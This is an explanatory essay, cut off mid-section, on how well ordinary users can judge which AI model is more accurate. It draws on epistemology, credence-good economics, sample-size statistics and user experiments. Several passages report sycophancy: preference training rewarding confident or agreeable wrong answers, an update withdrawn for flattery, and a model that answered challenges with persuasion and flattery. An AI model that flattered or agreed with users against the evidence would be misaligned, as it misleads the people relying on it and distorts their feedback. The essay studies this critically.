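# How Well Ordinary Users Can Judge Which AI Model Is More Accurate

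## What judging a model's accuracy involves

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in everyday language. Each runs on a language model, which its maker trains first to predict what comes next in very large amounts of text and then to be useful in conversation. People choose among these assistants, pay for some of them, rate their answers and vote on which of two is better. They usually do this as ordinary users, who have no special expertise in the question and don't routinely check the answers against other sources. Their ability to tell a more accurate model from a less accurate one affects which companies win customers. It also affects how later models behave, because companies train on users' reactions.

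Suppose a salaried employee who works from a spare room asks two AI assistants whether part of the rent is tax-deductible. One answers yes, explains how to calculate the share from the floor area, and advises keeping receipts. The other answers that only the self-employed can claim this deduction. Both sound confident. The employee has no accountant, doesn't know the tax rules, and must file by Friday.

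### Three judgements that are easy to mix up

The employee could be trying to judge whether the "yes" is true, which of the two answers is better, or which of the two assistants is right more often. Being good at one of these judgments does not make a person good at the others, even though it is natural to move from one to another ("this answer was wrong, so I'll use the other app from now on").

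Comparing two answers is in some ways easier than judging one alone. The employee may notice that the "yes" answer never mentions salaried workers, which is a reason to lean towards the "no" even without knowing the law. But the better of two answers can still be wrong. The true rule might depend on whether the employer requires home working, which neither assistant asked about. People can also prefer an answer for reasons other than accuracy, and the employee has an obvious reason to prefer the one that saves money.

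Accuracy is the share of a model's answers, or of the claims in them, that are true. Because it is a rate across many questions, a single comparison is weak evidence of which model is more accurate. Suppose one model is right on 90% of questions and another on 85%, and their mistakes are independent. On 13.5% of questions only the better model is right, and on 8.5% only the worse one is. A user who can always tell which answers are correct, and who picks whichever model is right the first time only one of them is, will choose the worse model about 39% of the time.

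Asking more questions reduces the effect of chance, but it does not help if one model's mistakes are harder to spot than the other's. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and the other 85%. A user recognises every right answer as right, but catches half of the better model's errors and only a tenth of the worse model's, perhaps because the worse model writes more smoothly. The better model will then seem right 95% of the time and the worse one 98.5%. This user judges about 91% of individual answers correctly but still ranks the models in the wrong order, however many questions they ask. The ranking is wrong because the user accepts a much larger share of the worse model's wrong answers as right, an error called false acceptance.

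Knowing which model is more accurate overall also doesn't tell a user whether its answer to a particular question is right. The philosopher Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, points out that a chatbot's error rate changes with the topic, the wording of the prompt and the version, and calls chatbots "moving targets". The same model may even give different answers to the same question. HealthDay (2026) reported a study in which ChatGPT alternated between true and false when asked to assess identical scientific claims.

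### The novice and the two experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) examined a version of the employee's problem: how a layperson can justifiably trust one expert over another when the two contradict each other. Goldman defined an expert as someone with a substantial stock of true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply it to new questions. The layperson either has no opinions in the field or doesn't trust them enough to use them as a check, and so must rely on evidence about the experts. Goldman listed five kinds: the arguments they give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

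Arguments are the evidence that assistants supply most freely, but a novice can't tell whether most of an expert's premises are true. Goldman calls such premises esoteric. The employee, for example, knows the rent but not who can claim the deduction. Goldman suggests that the novice can still judge indirectly, without following the substance. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes, and the other never manages a rebuttal, the novice may infer that the first knows more. But he warned that quick, smooth replies are an unreliable sign of knowledge, since well-coached witnesses give them too. Levy (2024) goes further in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, arguing that we should expect a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater.

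This kind of evidence is even weaker with chatbots. Magnus argues that people who sound like physicists tend to know some physics, because they usually pick up the content as they learn the language. Language models learn the style directly, so sounding like an expert doesn't show that they have the knowledge. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment with 308 participants that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Challenging the model may not help either. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which Boston Consulting Group professionals challenged output they believed was wrong. The harder they pushed, the more the model tried to persuade them, including with flattery.

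The employee could instead ask a third assistant and go with the majority. An essay from Bocconi University tells of a friend who does much the same, asking Claude or DeepSeek in order to estimate how accurate an answer is. Whether this works depends on a piece of probability that Goldman set out. Let H be the claim that the deduction is allowed. When assistant X endorses H, the odds on H should go up by the ratio of two chances: that X would endorse H if it were true, and that X would endorse it if it were false. When Y then agrees, the odds get multiplied again, by

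P(Y endorses H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y endorses H, given that X does and H is false).

Suppose X endorses true claims of this sort 80% of the time and false ones 20% of the time. If the employee starts from even odds, X's "yes" raises their confidence to 80%. If Y is equally good and makes its mistakes independently, Y's agreement raises it to 94%. But if Y echoes X nine times in ten whether X is right or wrong, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9, and the confidence should stay at 80%. Goldman's example is a guru with slavish followers, but even if Y sometimes disagrees with X, its agreement adds no evidence when it is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right.

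Magnus concludes that asking several chatbots is little better than asking one. That seems too strong as a general rule. Goldman's test requires only partial independence, and a second model passes if it disagrees with the first somewhat more often when the first is wrong than when it is right. Models from different companies learn from overlapping text and presumably share some errors as a result, but a flat contradiction like the employee's still shows that at least one of them is wrong. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. The more pressing problem for users is that they would need to know how often two models are wrong together, and Levy argues that working out how independent human experts are itself takes expertise.

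AI assistants have no degrees, so their closest equivalents to credentials are benchmark scores (results on a fixed set of questions with known answers), leaderboard rankings, and the company's name. These can be informative to users who know how to interpret them, but *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) bases its economic model on the premise that only some users do. Other users may judge a model by the product it appears in. A commentary in Tech Policy Press notes that AI answers gain credibility just by appearing inside search engines and email programs that people already trust.

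Financial interests matter a good deal in judging human experts. Goldman cites a review of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those paid for by drug companies. Such evidence rarely shows which of two AI assistants is more accurate, because neither company gains from the employee's tax return and both want the employee to come back. Their shared interest in repeat use is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of a pleasing answer from either assistant.

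Goldman thought that track record might be the best evidence for novices. They may be unable to check a statement now but able to check it later. Hardly anyone today can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone outside there will know. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must have some special way of knowing. In one respect, chatbots suit this method better than people do, because a user can ask one dozens of questions in an afternoon, including some the user can already answer.

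A model's accuracy on those questions may not carry over to the next one. Magnus observes that a chatbot might stop being reliable exactly where the user's own knowledge ends, which would be a coincidence with an ordinary source. In 2023, ChatGPT could give a decent account of a much-discussed argument in the philosophy of science and then, asked about the little-known "James–Rudner–Douglas thesis", credit it to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A current model may well do better on this example, but people still test an assistant on what they know, which is often what many others have written about, and then rely on it for something more obscure. An update can also change the model after the user has tested it.

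Levy argues that applying any of Goldman's criteria properly takes the very expertise the novice lacks, so in practice people use them to extend trust from sources they already rely on to new ones. This fits the employee fairly well. Someone who trusts the tax office can check both assistants against its website, and many assistants now link to pages that make this quicker. But that person is then checking the answers rather than choosing between two experts, and ordinary users seldom check.

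### Whether mistakes ever come to light

A track record can build up only if errors eventually become visible, and economists classify goods by a similar test. Phillip Nelson in 1970 distinguished search goods, such as a shirt, which a buyer can assess before paying, from experience goods, such as a restaurant meal, which a buyer can assess by using them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even afterwards. Car repair is the usual example, because the owner can tell that the engine runs again but not whether it needed the new part. What buyers know seems to affect what they get. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician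 or a member of a physician's family.

An AI assistant is a search good, an experience good and a credence good at once. Users can see its price, speed and interface almost immediately. Code is an experience good when it crashes on the first run, but a credence good when it works on ordinary files and silently drops rows from unusual ones. Zhang and colleagues and *The Graded Kilobyte* (2026), a paper on markets for AI computation, both use this second kind of faulty code as an example. A recipe is mostly an experience good because the user can see whether the cake rises, though advice on how long cooked rice keeps is harder to check. Legal and tax advice is the hardest of these to judge. If an employee claims a deduction on an assistant's advice and nobody audits the return, the employee can't tell whether the advice was right.

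Historical facts are harder to classify. Anyone can look up the year of a treaty in a minute, but a user who relies on the wrong year won't discover the mistake from anything that happens afterwards. Such an answer is close to a search good for a user who checks it and is a credence good for one who doesn't. The class therefore depends partly on the user and on how much effort checking takes them.

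Whether users can check a model's answers also affects how much they can learn from practice. In *Algorithmic advice as a credence good*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022) gave 1,263 people an estimation task with advice from an algorithm, and found that they could not verify the algorithm's quality. Explaining how the algorithm worked helped people notice its bias but made their decisions worse. Showing another group the correct answer after every round improved decisions. This suggests that people lack feedback, and everyday users of an assistant are rarely shown the correct answer. The result may not fully apply to chatbots, because the adviser in the study was a simple algorithm.

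Economists who write about AI differ on which class of good to assume. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) assumes that consumers discover a system's quality once they have used it, while *The Graded Kilobyte* treats AI output as largely a credence good. Each assumption fits only some uses. Unlike a dishonest mechanic, who knows that the part he replaced was fine, a company selling an assistant usually doesn't know whether a particular answer was right, so users can go on buying errors without anybody cheating them.

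### How users' judgements get back into the models

Companies also train models on people's preferences. In preference training, raters or users see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model learns from many such marks to predict which answers people will favour, and the company adjusts the assistant so that its answers score highly on that prediction. Companies can also use thumbs-up clicks, usage data and votes from arenas, which are public sites where visitors compare two unnamed models. In this procedure, an answer is checked for accuracy only if the person marking it does so. Raters' random errors mostly cancel out over many comparisons, but a bias that most raters share does not. If people tend to favour a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one, the assistant learns to sound confident. Companies can counter this with tasks that a program can mark,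 such as mathematics and code, but most advice can't be checked that way. The best-known failure of preference training is probably the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew for being too flattering.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the evidence warrants. *Lighthouse* (2026), a paper on a digital assistant for civil rights archives, notes that people often attribute it to biases in human feedback. Sycophancy differs from plain inaccuracy, and a test can miss it. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes two chatbots built for an experiment on novices. They were designed to be equally accurate when the user has no misconception, and to differ only in how readily they go along with a user who has one. The two would score about the same on neutrally worded questions, but an employee who types "I can deduct the spare room, right?"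 might get opposite answers from them.

Companies compete for users, who choose the assistants they prefer. If users can tell which models are more accurate, even slowly and roughly, companies have a reason to make their assistants truthful. But competition encourages sycophancy if users mistake agreeable errors for the truth. The outcome depends on how closely users' preferences match accuracy in each kind of use, and on whether their errors are random or biased in the same direction.

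## How many questions it takes to tell two models apart

Suppose again that one model is right on 90% of questions and another on 85%. A user who always recognises a wrong answer asks one model ten questions and the other ten different questions, then counts the right answers. The better model scores higher only about 49% of the time. The two tie about 26% of the time, and the worse model scores higher about 24% of the time.

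These figures come from the binomial distribution. A model with accuracy p gets exactly k questions right out of ten with probability

C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k),

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of ten. The 90% model gets all ten right 35% of the time, and the 85% model does so 20% of the time. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for every pair of scores, and adding up the pairs in which the worse model scores higher, gives the 24%.

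### How many questions a perfect judge needs

Statisticians plan a comparison by deciding how often they are willing to be wrong. Testing at the 5% level means that if two models were equally accurate, the test would declare a difference only 5% of the time. A test with 80% power detects a real gap of the expected size 80% of the time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to turn these two choices into a number of questions. If the models have accuracies p and r and get different questions, each model needs

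n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + r(1 − r)] / (p − r)²

questions. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and the 0.84 to 80% power. The terms in square brackets measure how much right-or-wrong results scatter by chance. For 90% and 85% they add up to 0.2175, and the squared gap is 0.0025, so each model needs about 680 questions.

That is a scientist's standard, and someone choosing an app can reasonably accept a lower one. A user who picks whichever model scores higher needs to ask each model about 160 questions for a 90% chance of picking the better one. Choosing wrongly also does little harm when the gap is small, since the worse model here makes only five more mistakes per hundred questions. But the user still has to check 320 answers and judge every one correctly.

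Asking both models the same questions can reduce the number a lot. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't help to separate them. The standard test for this case, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains, uses the questions on which the models disagree. Let a be the share of questions that only the better model gets right, and b the share that only the worse one gets right. The formula becomes

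n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a + b − (a − b)²] / (a − b)²

If a is 7% and b is 2%, the gap is still five points, but about 275 shared questions are enough. This smaller number depends on the models making many of the same mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, a would be 13.5% and b 8.5%, and the formula would again give about 680 questions.

Two models become harder to tell apart as AI improves, because errors become rarer. In every row below, the better model makes half as many errors as the worse one.

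| Accuracy of the two models | Different questions needed per model |
|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | about 200 |
| 95% and 90% | about 430 |
| 98% and 96% | about 1,140 |
| 99% and 98% | about 2,320 |

With models at 98% and 96%, a user who asks each one ten questions will see no errors at all 54% of the time.

Professionals also have trouble telling close models apart. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models' test results, notes that a two-point gap on a few thousand questions is often within the noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations also understate this noise, with standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small.

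### How rarely leading models fail on easy questions

Many people test a new model with questions they find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions of this kind, including how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so their results overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. Even so, the five best models were right on 96 to 98% of single tries. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol 97.3%. If those were their true accuracies, detecting the difference would take about 15,000 different questions per model.

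Kelly and colleagues were mainly interested in consistency. They grouped the prompts into families of four close variants, ran each prompt six times, and calculated how often a model would get all four variants right on four tries each. The top five models did so for 85.8% of families on average. Gaps between models that look small on a single try are much larger by this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on getting all 16 right. The difference in consistency matters to someone who relies on an assistant for the same sort of task every day, but a few tries will rarely reveal it.

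Asking a new question tells a user more than repeating an old one. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had fallen at random, it would have got all 16 tries right in about 70% of families. It did so in 92.4%, because its errors were concentrated on the same few prompts. Asking this model the same question four times therefore tells a user little more than asking once. Other models are less predictable. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others.

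Related questions can also provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Miller examined a reading test with about 9,600 questions on 588 passages. When he accounted for models' tendency to get questions on the same passage right or wrong together, the standard error was three times as large. Ten questions about one tax return may similarly provide much less information than ten unrelated questions.

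Kelly and colleagues also found that different models tend to fail on the same prompts. In prompt families where at least three models failed, the most-failed variant accounted for an average of 61% of the failed tries, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random variant. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Shared failures make it more useful to ask both models the same questions. They also make checking one assistant's answer against another's less reliable.

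### Random mistakes by the user

Ordinary users don't recognise every error. Suppose a user labels each answer correctly, as right or wrong, with probability q, whichever model wrote it. An answer looks right to this user if it is right and they see that, or if it is wrong and they miss the error. A model with accuracy p will therefore seem to have an accuracy of

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)p

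The gap a user sees between two models is the true gap multiplied by 2q − 1, where q is the share of answers the user labels correctly. At q = 0.9, the user sees a four-point gap between the 90% and 85% models and needs about 1,570 questions per model to detect it. At q = 0.7, the models appear to be right 66% and 64% of the time, and the user needs about 8,900 questions per model. At q = 0.5, the user is guessing and sees no gap.

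With only ten questions per model, the user with q = 0.7 does little better than chance. The better model leads 44% of the time and the worse one 37%. But this user's mistakes are random, so with enough questions they would average out and the user would rank the models correctly.

### Mistakes that favour one model

Mistakes that favour one model don't average out. Suppose the user accepts 95% of right answers from both models, but accepts 20% of the better model's wrong answers and 60% of the worse model's. The better model will seem right on

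0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 87.5%

of questions, and the worse one on

0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.60 = 89.75%.

If the user accepts more than 45% of the worse model's errors, the worse model appears more accurate, and a larger sample makes the user more confident in that wrong ranking. With about 3,100 questions per model, the user in this example would have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference in favour of the worse model.

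In these examples, the user with q = 0.7 is much less careful than the biased user, who labels 93.5% of the better model's answers correctly and about 87% of the worse model's. But a careless, impartial user is better at ranking models over the long run than a careful user with a consistent blind spot.

### What a crowd of users can correct

Companies and arenas collect judgements from very large numbers of people, and the classic argument for trusting such crowds is Condorcet's jury theorem, proved in 1785. If voters choosing between two options err independently and each has a better than even chance of being right, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. The majority becomes almost certain to be wrong if each voter's chance is worse than even.

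Suppose each user asks the 90% model and the 85% model ten different questions each, votes for whichever seems more accurate, and tosses a coin if they tie. The table shows how often the better model wins.

| How the users judge answers | One user | Majority of 101 | Majority of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They label every answer correctly | 63% | over 99% | almost 100% |
| They label 70% of answers correctly, at random | 54% | 77% | 99% |
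| They accept 20% of the better model's errors and 60% of the worse one's | 44% | 11% | under 0.1% |

A thousand users who are each only slightly more accurate than a coin flip can rank the models reliably if their mistakes are independent. But if they all tend to prefer the same kind of wrong answer, each new vote mostly repeats the mistake in the earlier ones, and the group will almost always rank the models wrongly. Arena rankings move around partly because samples are small, and collecting more votes fixes that but doesn't correct mistakes that users share.

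In *'Identify the Expert'*, Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues (2023) show how a shared blind spot can affect which adviser people choose. They gave 600 people in England and Wales ten economics questions, each with two possible answers. After answering each question, participants saw what two computerised advisers recommended. The Expert always gave the answer academic economists agreed on. The Populist gave whichever answer had been more popular with an earlier sample of 120 laypeople, and was right on four of the ten. Participants knew how both advisers worked but didn't know which was which. They then picked one to answer all the questions for them, and earned £3.15 if they picked the Expert and £1.05 if they picked the Populist.

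The advisers' accuracies differed by 60 points, which a perfect judge would notice within a few questions. In the basic version, only 32.5% of participants picked the Expert, which is worse than chance. Excluding ties, 85% picked the adviser who had agreed with them more often.

Agreement is a sensible clue for someone who knows the subject. These participants mostly didn't, and their confidence was a poor guide to when they were right. On one question, 401 of the 600 answered wrongly while rating their confidence at 70 or more out of 100. Alysandratos and colleagues calculated that, in the basic version, a perfectly logical person starting from each participant's own answers and confidence ratings would have found the Expert only 28.5% of the time. Faulty reasoning was therefore not the main problem in that version.

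Another 200 participants learned how many questions they had answered correctly, which is usually enough to identify the Expert, who is always right. Someone who got five right must have agreed with the Expert on exactly five questions, so they can pick the adviser with five matches unless both have five. Still, only 42% picked the Expert. A further 200 saw another person's answers and score instead of their own, and 34% of them picked the Expert, so pride in one's own answers doesn't seem to explain the failure.

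A majority vote would have chosen the Populist in all three groups. The experiment is a hard case because lay opinion was wrong on most of the questions. When most people already know the answer, an adviser who agrees with them is likely to be right. But people often ask an assistant because they don't know the answer, and they may still have a mistaken hunch.

### What people conclude from a few tries

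Users could partly make up for small samples by treating their conclusions as tentative, but research on intuitive statistics suggests that people tend to do the opposite. In *Belief in the law of small numbers* (1971, reprinted 1982), Tversky and Kahneman asked people at psychologists' meetings to suppose that an experiment on 20 subjects had given a significant result (z = 2.23). They then asked how likely the result was to be significant again, by a one-tailed test, in a new group of ten.

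In a 1971 study, 84 professional psychologists estimated the chance that a significant experimental result (z = 2.23) would be significant again in a new group half the size. Their median answer was 85%. If the true effect is exactly as large as the first experiment suggested, the expected z in the smaller group is 2.23/√2, or about 1.58. Significance requires 1.645, so the chance is about 47%. These psychologists had more statistical training than most users of AI assistants.

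Tversky and Kahneman jokingly named this mistake the "law of small numbers", after the law of large numbers, the principle that large samples tend to resemble the population they come from. People who make the mistake expect small samples to do so too. In a passage quoted in Effectiviology's *The Law of Small Numbers*, Tversky and Kahneman explain that experience doesn't correct this mistake because people who make it find a causal explanation for every surprising result, and so rarely notice chance at work. For instance, a user who gets three bad answers in a week may decide that the company has made the model worse.

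People also have to decide what a model's answer to one question implies about its answers to others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such judgements. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw whether it had got another question right, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in standard tests of language models and ranged from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

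For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of how it would do on the other. A program trained on the data could predict fairly well which pairs would change people's estimates, and it predicted changes more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%). A wrong answer to a basic question about colour could lower people's expectations for a hard chemistry question, but a right one barely raised them.

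These inferences can cancel out a model's advantage. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all of mathematics, and get more wrong answers than a user who gives the simpler model only arithmetic problems.

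To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers compared the performance of eight of them with the expectations the program predicted. They scored each model on how well the two matched, with heavier or lighter penalties for trusting a wrong answer. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when missed opportunities and misplaced trust counted equally, but it came last when the penalties suited a user who needs to be 99% sure before relying on a model. The second result is fragile because the scores were close: GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model, a much smaller one, scored 0.392. The test also used 500 sampled pairs of questions and predicted human beliefs instead of measured ones, and all eight models are long out of date. The more durable finding is that people generalise in predictable ways, which a model's abilities need not follow.

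### Treating a model's errors like a person's

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested the hypothesis that people judge an AI as they would a person, and so expect it to struggle with whatever people find hard. They collected 414 multiple-choice questions from international school mathematics tests and measured how often adults got each one wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% of the questions right, and its success was unrelated to how hard they were for people.

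The researchers then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results accurately. Participants gave it about a 90% chance of being right on the questions that were easiest for people and about 65% on the hardest. They overestimated it on the easy questions and underestimated it on the hard ones.

Participants still made this mistake after seeing an actual result. They raised their expectations more after ChatGPT solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one, and lowered them more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one. But for this version of ChatGPT, failing an easy problem was no worse a sign than failing a hard one. The participants' approach is reasonable for judging students, because a student who can't do simple sums probably can't do algebra. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that participants expected an AI's different abilities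 to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence that they didn't.

Current models are far more accurate, but they still fail at different tasks from people. Kelly and colleagues compared people's and models' results across 19 types of task and found a negative correlation (−0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models. The researchers wrote the questions to make models fail, which may exaggerate the contrast. They also found that when one of the top 12 models failed a prompt, it was only slightly more likely to fail close variants of it. A model's mistake in counting the mugs in a picture is therefore weak evidence about how it would do on a nearly identical picture, and presumably even weaker evidence about its tax advice.

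A field experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux shows how this affects the choice of an assistant. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes made by Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. One group saw understandable misreadings of the question, and the other saw strange ones. If someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, an understandable mistake might be to explain where to install it, and a strange one might be to recommend baby food. Afterwards, 49% of parents shown the understandable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those shown the strange ones. Parents had rated the two sets of answers as equally useless, and both came from the same chatbot, which usually answered well. A user comparing two equally accurate assistants could similarly reject the one with the odder mistakes.

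### Learning from experience

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether practice corrects these impressions. They gave 117 people 60 mathematics problems, 30 from an easy set and 30 from a hard set. For each problem, participants chose whether to rely on a human or on the AI, and then saw whether the one they chose had answered correctly. Humans were more accurate on the easy set (78% against 66%), and the AI was much more accurate on the hard set (66% against 23%). Participants then made a final choice for each set.

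The researchers also varied how human the AI seemed. When it had a name and typed out its answers, 55% of participants ended up choosing the best combination, humans for the easy set and the AI for the hard one, while 34% wrongly chose the AI for both. When the researchers presented it as a black box, 73% ended up choosing the best combination and 15% chose the AI for both.

Some of these errors were probably bad luck. Reliably detecting a 12-point gap takes about 220 questions on each side, and participants had 30 easy problems to divide between the two. Someone who split them evenly and kept a perfect tally would still see the AI tied or ahead on them about 30% of the time. But chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the two versions, since both groups faced the same odds. Making the AI seem less human apparently helped people learn from the results they saw.

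These participants were also told after every choice whether it was right, an advantage that users of assistants mostly lack. Without such feedback, people may learn little. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment in which people received an AI's recommendations but were never told the true answers, and as a group they showed no sign of learning over time. The experiment by Biermann and colleagues on feedback suggests the same. But even people who were given the correct answer every time would need hundreds of questions to tell two good models apart.

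## Experiments on spotting wrong answers

How well people can rank two models depends on how many of each model's wrong answers they accept as correct. Researchers measure this by grading a set of answers and then asking other people which ones are correct.

### The model's confidence and the user's

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it calculates a probability for each option. Answers with higher probabilities tend to be right more often, but people who use an assistant normally see only its text, which may sound equally sure whatever the probability. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the information in these probabilities reaches users. They treated the probability of the chosen answer as the model's confidence. Participants read the question and the model's explanation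 of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared the model's confidence and the participants' estimates with whether the answers were actually right, in two ways.

Calibration is how closely confidence matches the rate of correct answers. To measure it, the researchers grouped answers by confidence, took the difference between the average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averaged these differences, weighting each by the size of its group. Suppose a user is 90% confident in 60 answers, of which 60% are right, and 50% confident in another 40, of which 50% are right. The user's calibration error is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18. The calibration gap is the difference between people's calibration error and the model's.

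Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Someone who gives 60% confidence to every answer from a model that is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The researchers measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The discrimination gap is the difference between the model's score and people's.

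In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States each judged 40 answers from a single model. Two of the three groups saw exam questions from ten subjects, and the third saw trivia questions.

| Model and questions | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, people | Discrimination, model | Discrimination, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exams | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, exams | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
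| A small version of GPT-4o, trivia | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Participants were only slightly better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones, whichever model they saw. The calibration gap was small for the trivia but large for the exam questions, mostly because participants were too confident in the exam answers.

In the exam experiments, participants also gave their own answer after seeing the model's. They accepted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they rejected it, their own answer was right 33% of the time and the model's was right 39% of the time. People who thought they knew a subject well were not detectably better at judging answers about it.

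The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The trivia model got 63% of the chosen questions right, compared with 85% of the larger set they came from. The participants were therefore judging a model on questions that were hard for it, and they couldn't look anything up. All three models are long out of date.

### Longer explanations

A second experiment, with 179 people, varied how the models explained their answers. Each explanation began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. The explanation was long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words), or a single sentence of about nine words with no reasoning. The researchers spread these nine combinations evenly over the questions, so the stated confidence often didn't match the model's real confidence.

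Participants were less confident in answers that opened with "I am not sure" and more confident in answers with longer explanations. But reading a hundred words of reasoning didn't help them tell which answers were wrong. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence that gave no reasoning, and the statistical test moderately favoured there being no real difference.

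Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its confidence, by keeping only the ratings where the two agreed. People's discrimination rose to between 0.65 and 0.69, and their calibration error fell for all three models. The researchers had picked the cut-offs between "sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure" that worked best on the same data, which inflates the improvement, but many other cut-offs also gave an improvement. A third experiment, in which 81 people read the original explanations rewritten to sound more or less sure, produced similar figures. So people have difficulty partly because the text leaves out information that the model's probabilities contain. Participants' own answers to the exam questions didn't improve, however.

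### Medical decisions with a chatbot

Outside such experiments, people have to phrase the question themselves, and they often get several suggestions to choose from. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied this process in a preregistered randomised experiment. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

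The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK, who each worked through one or two scenarios. Participants chose a response and named the medical conditions they had considered. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the best response 56.3% of the time. In each group of people using the same models, fewer than 34.5% of answers named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% gave the best response. The control group chose the best response about as often as the chatbot users did, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

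Some of the loss happened before the models suggested anything. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16, the user's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

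The rest of the loss, which was the larger part, came when users decided what to take from the conversation. If everyone whose chatbot mentioned a relevant condition had written it down, about two thirds of the answers would have included one, but only about a third did. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, and 38.7% of those were correct. Picking suggestions at random would have given about 34%, so users' judgement added less than five percentage points.

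That comparison is rough, because some users may have listed conditions they thought of themselves. Participants also weren't ill, and they received £2.25 however well they did. The conversations took place in autumn 2024, and newer models may be better at asking for the missing symptoms. But more knowledge alone wouldn't have helped much, since the models already recognised the conditions almost every time when given the full scenario.

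In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge finished answers rather than chat with an AI. They took 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians graded the AI's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low.

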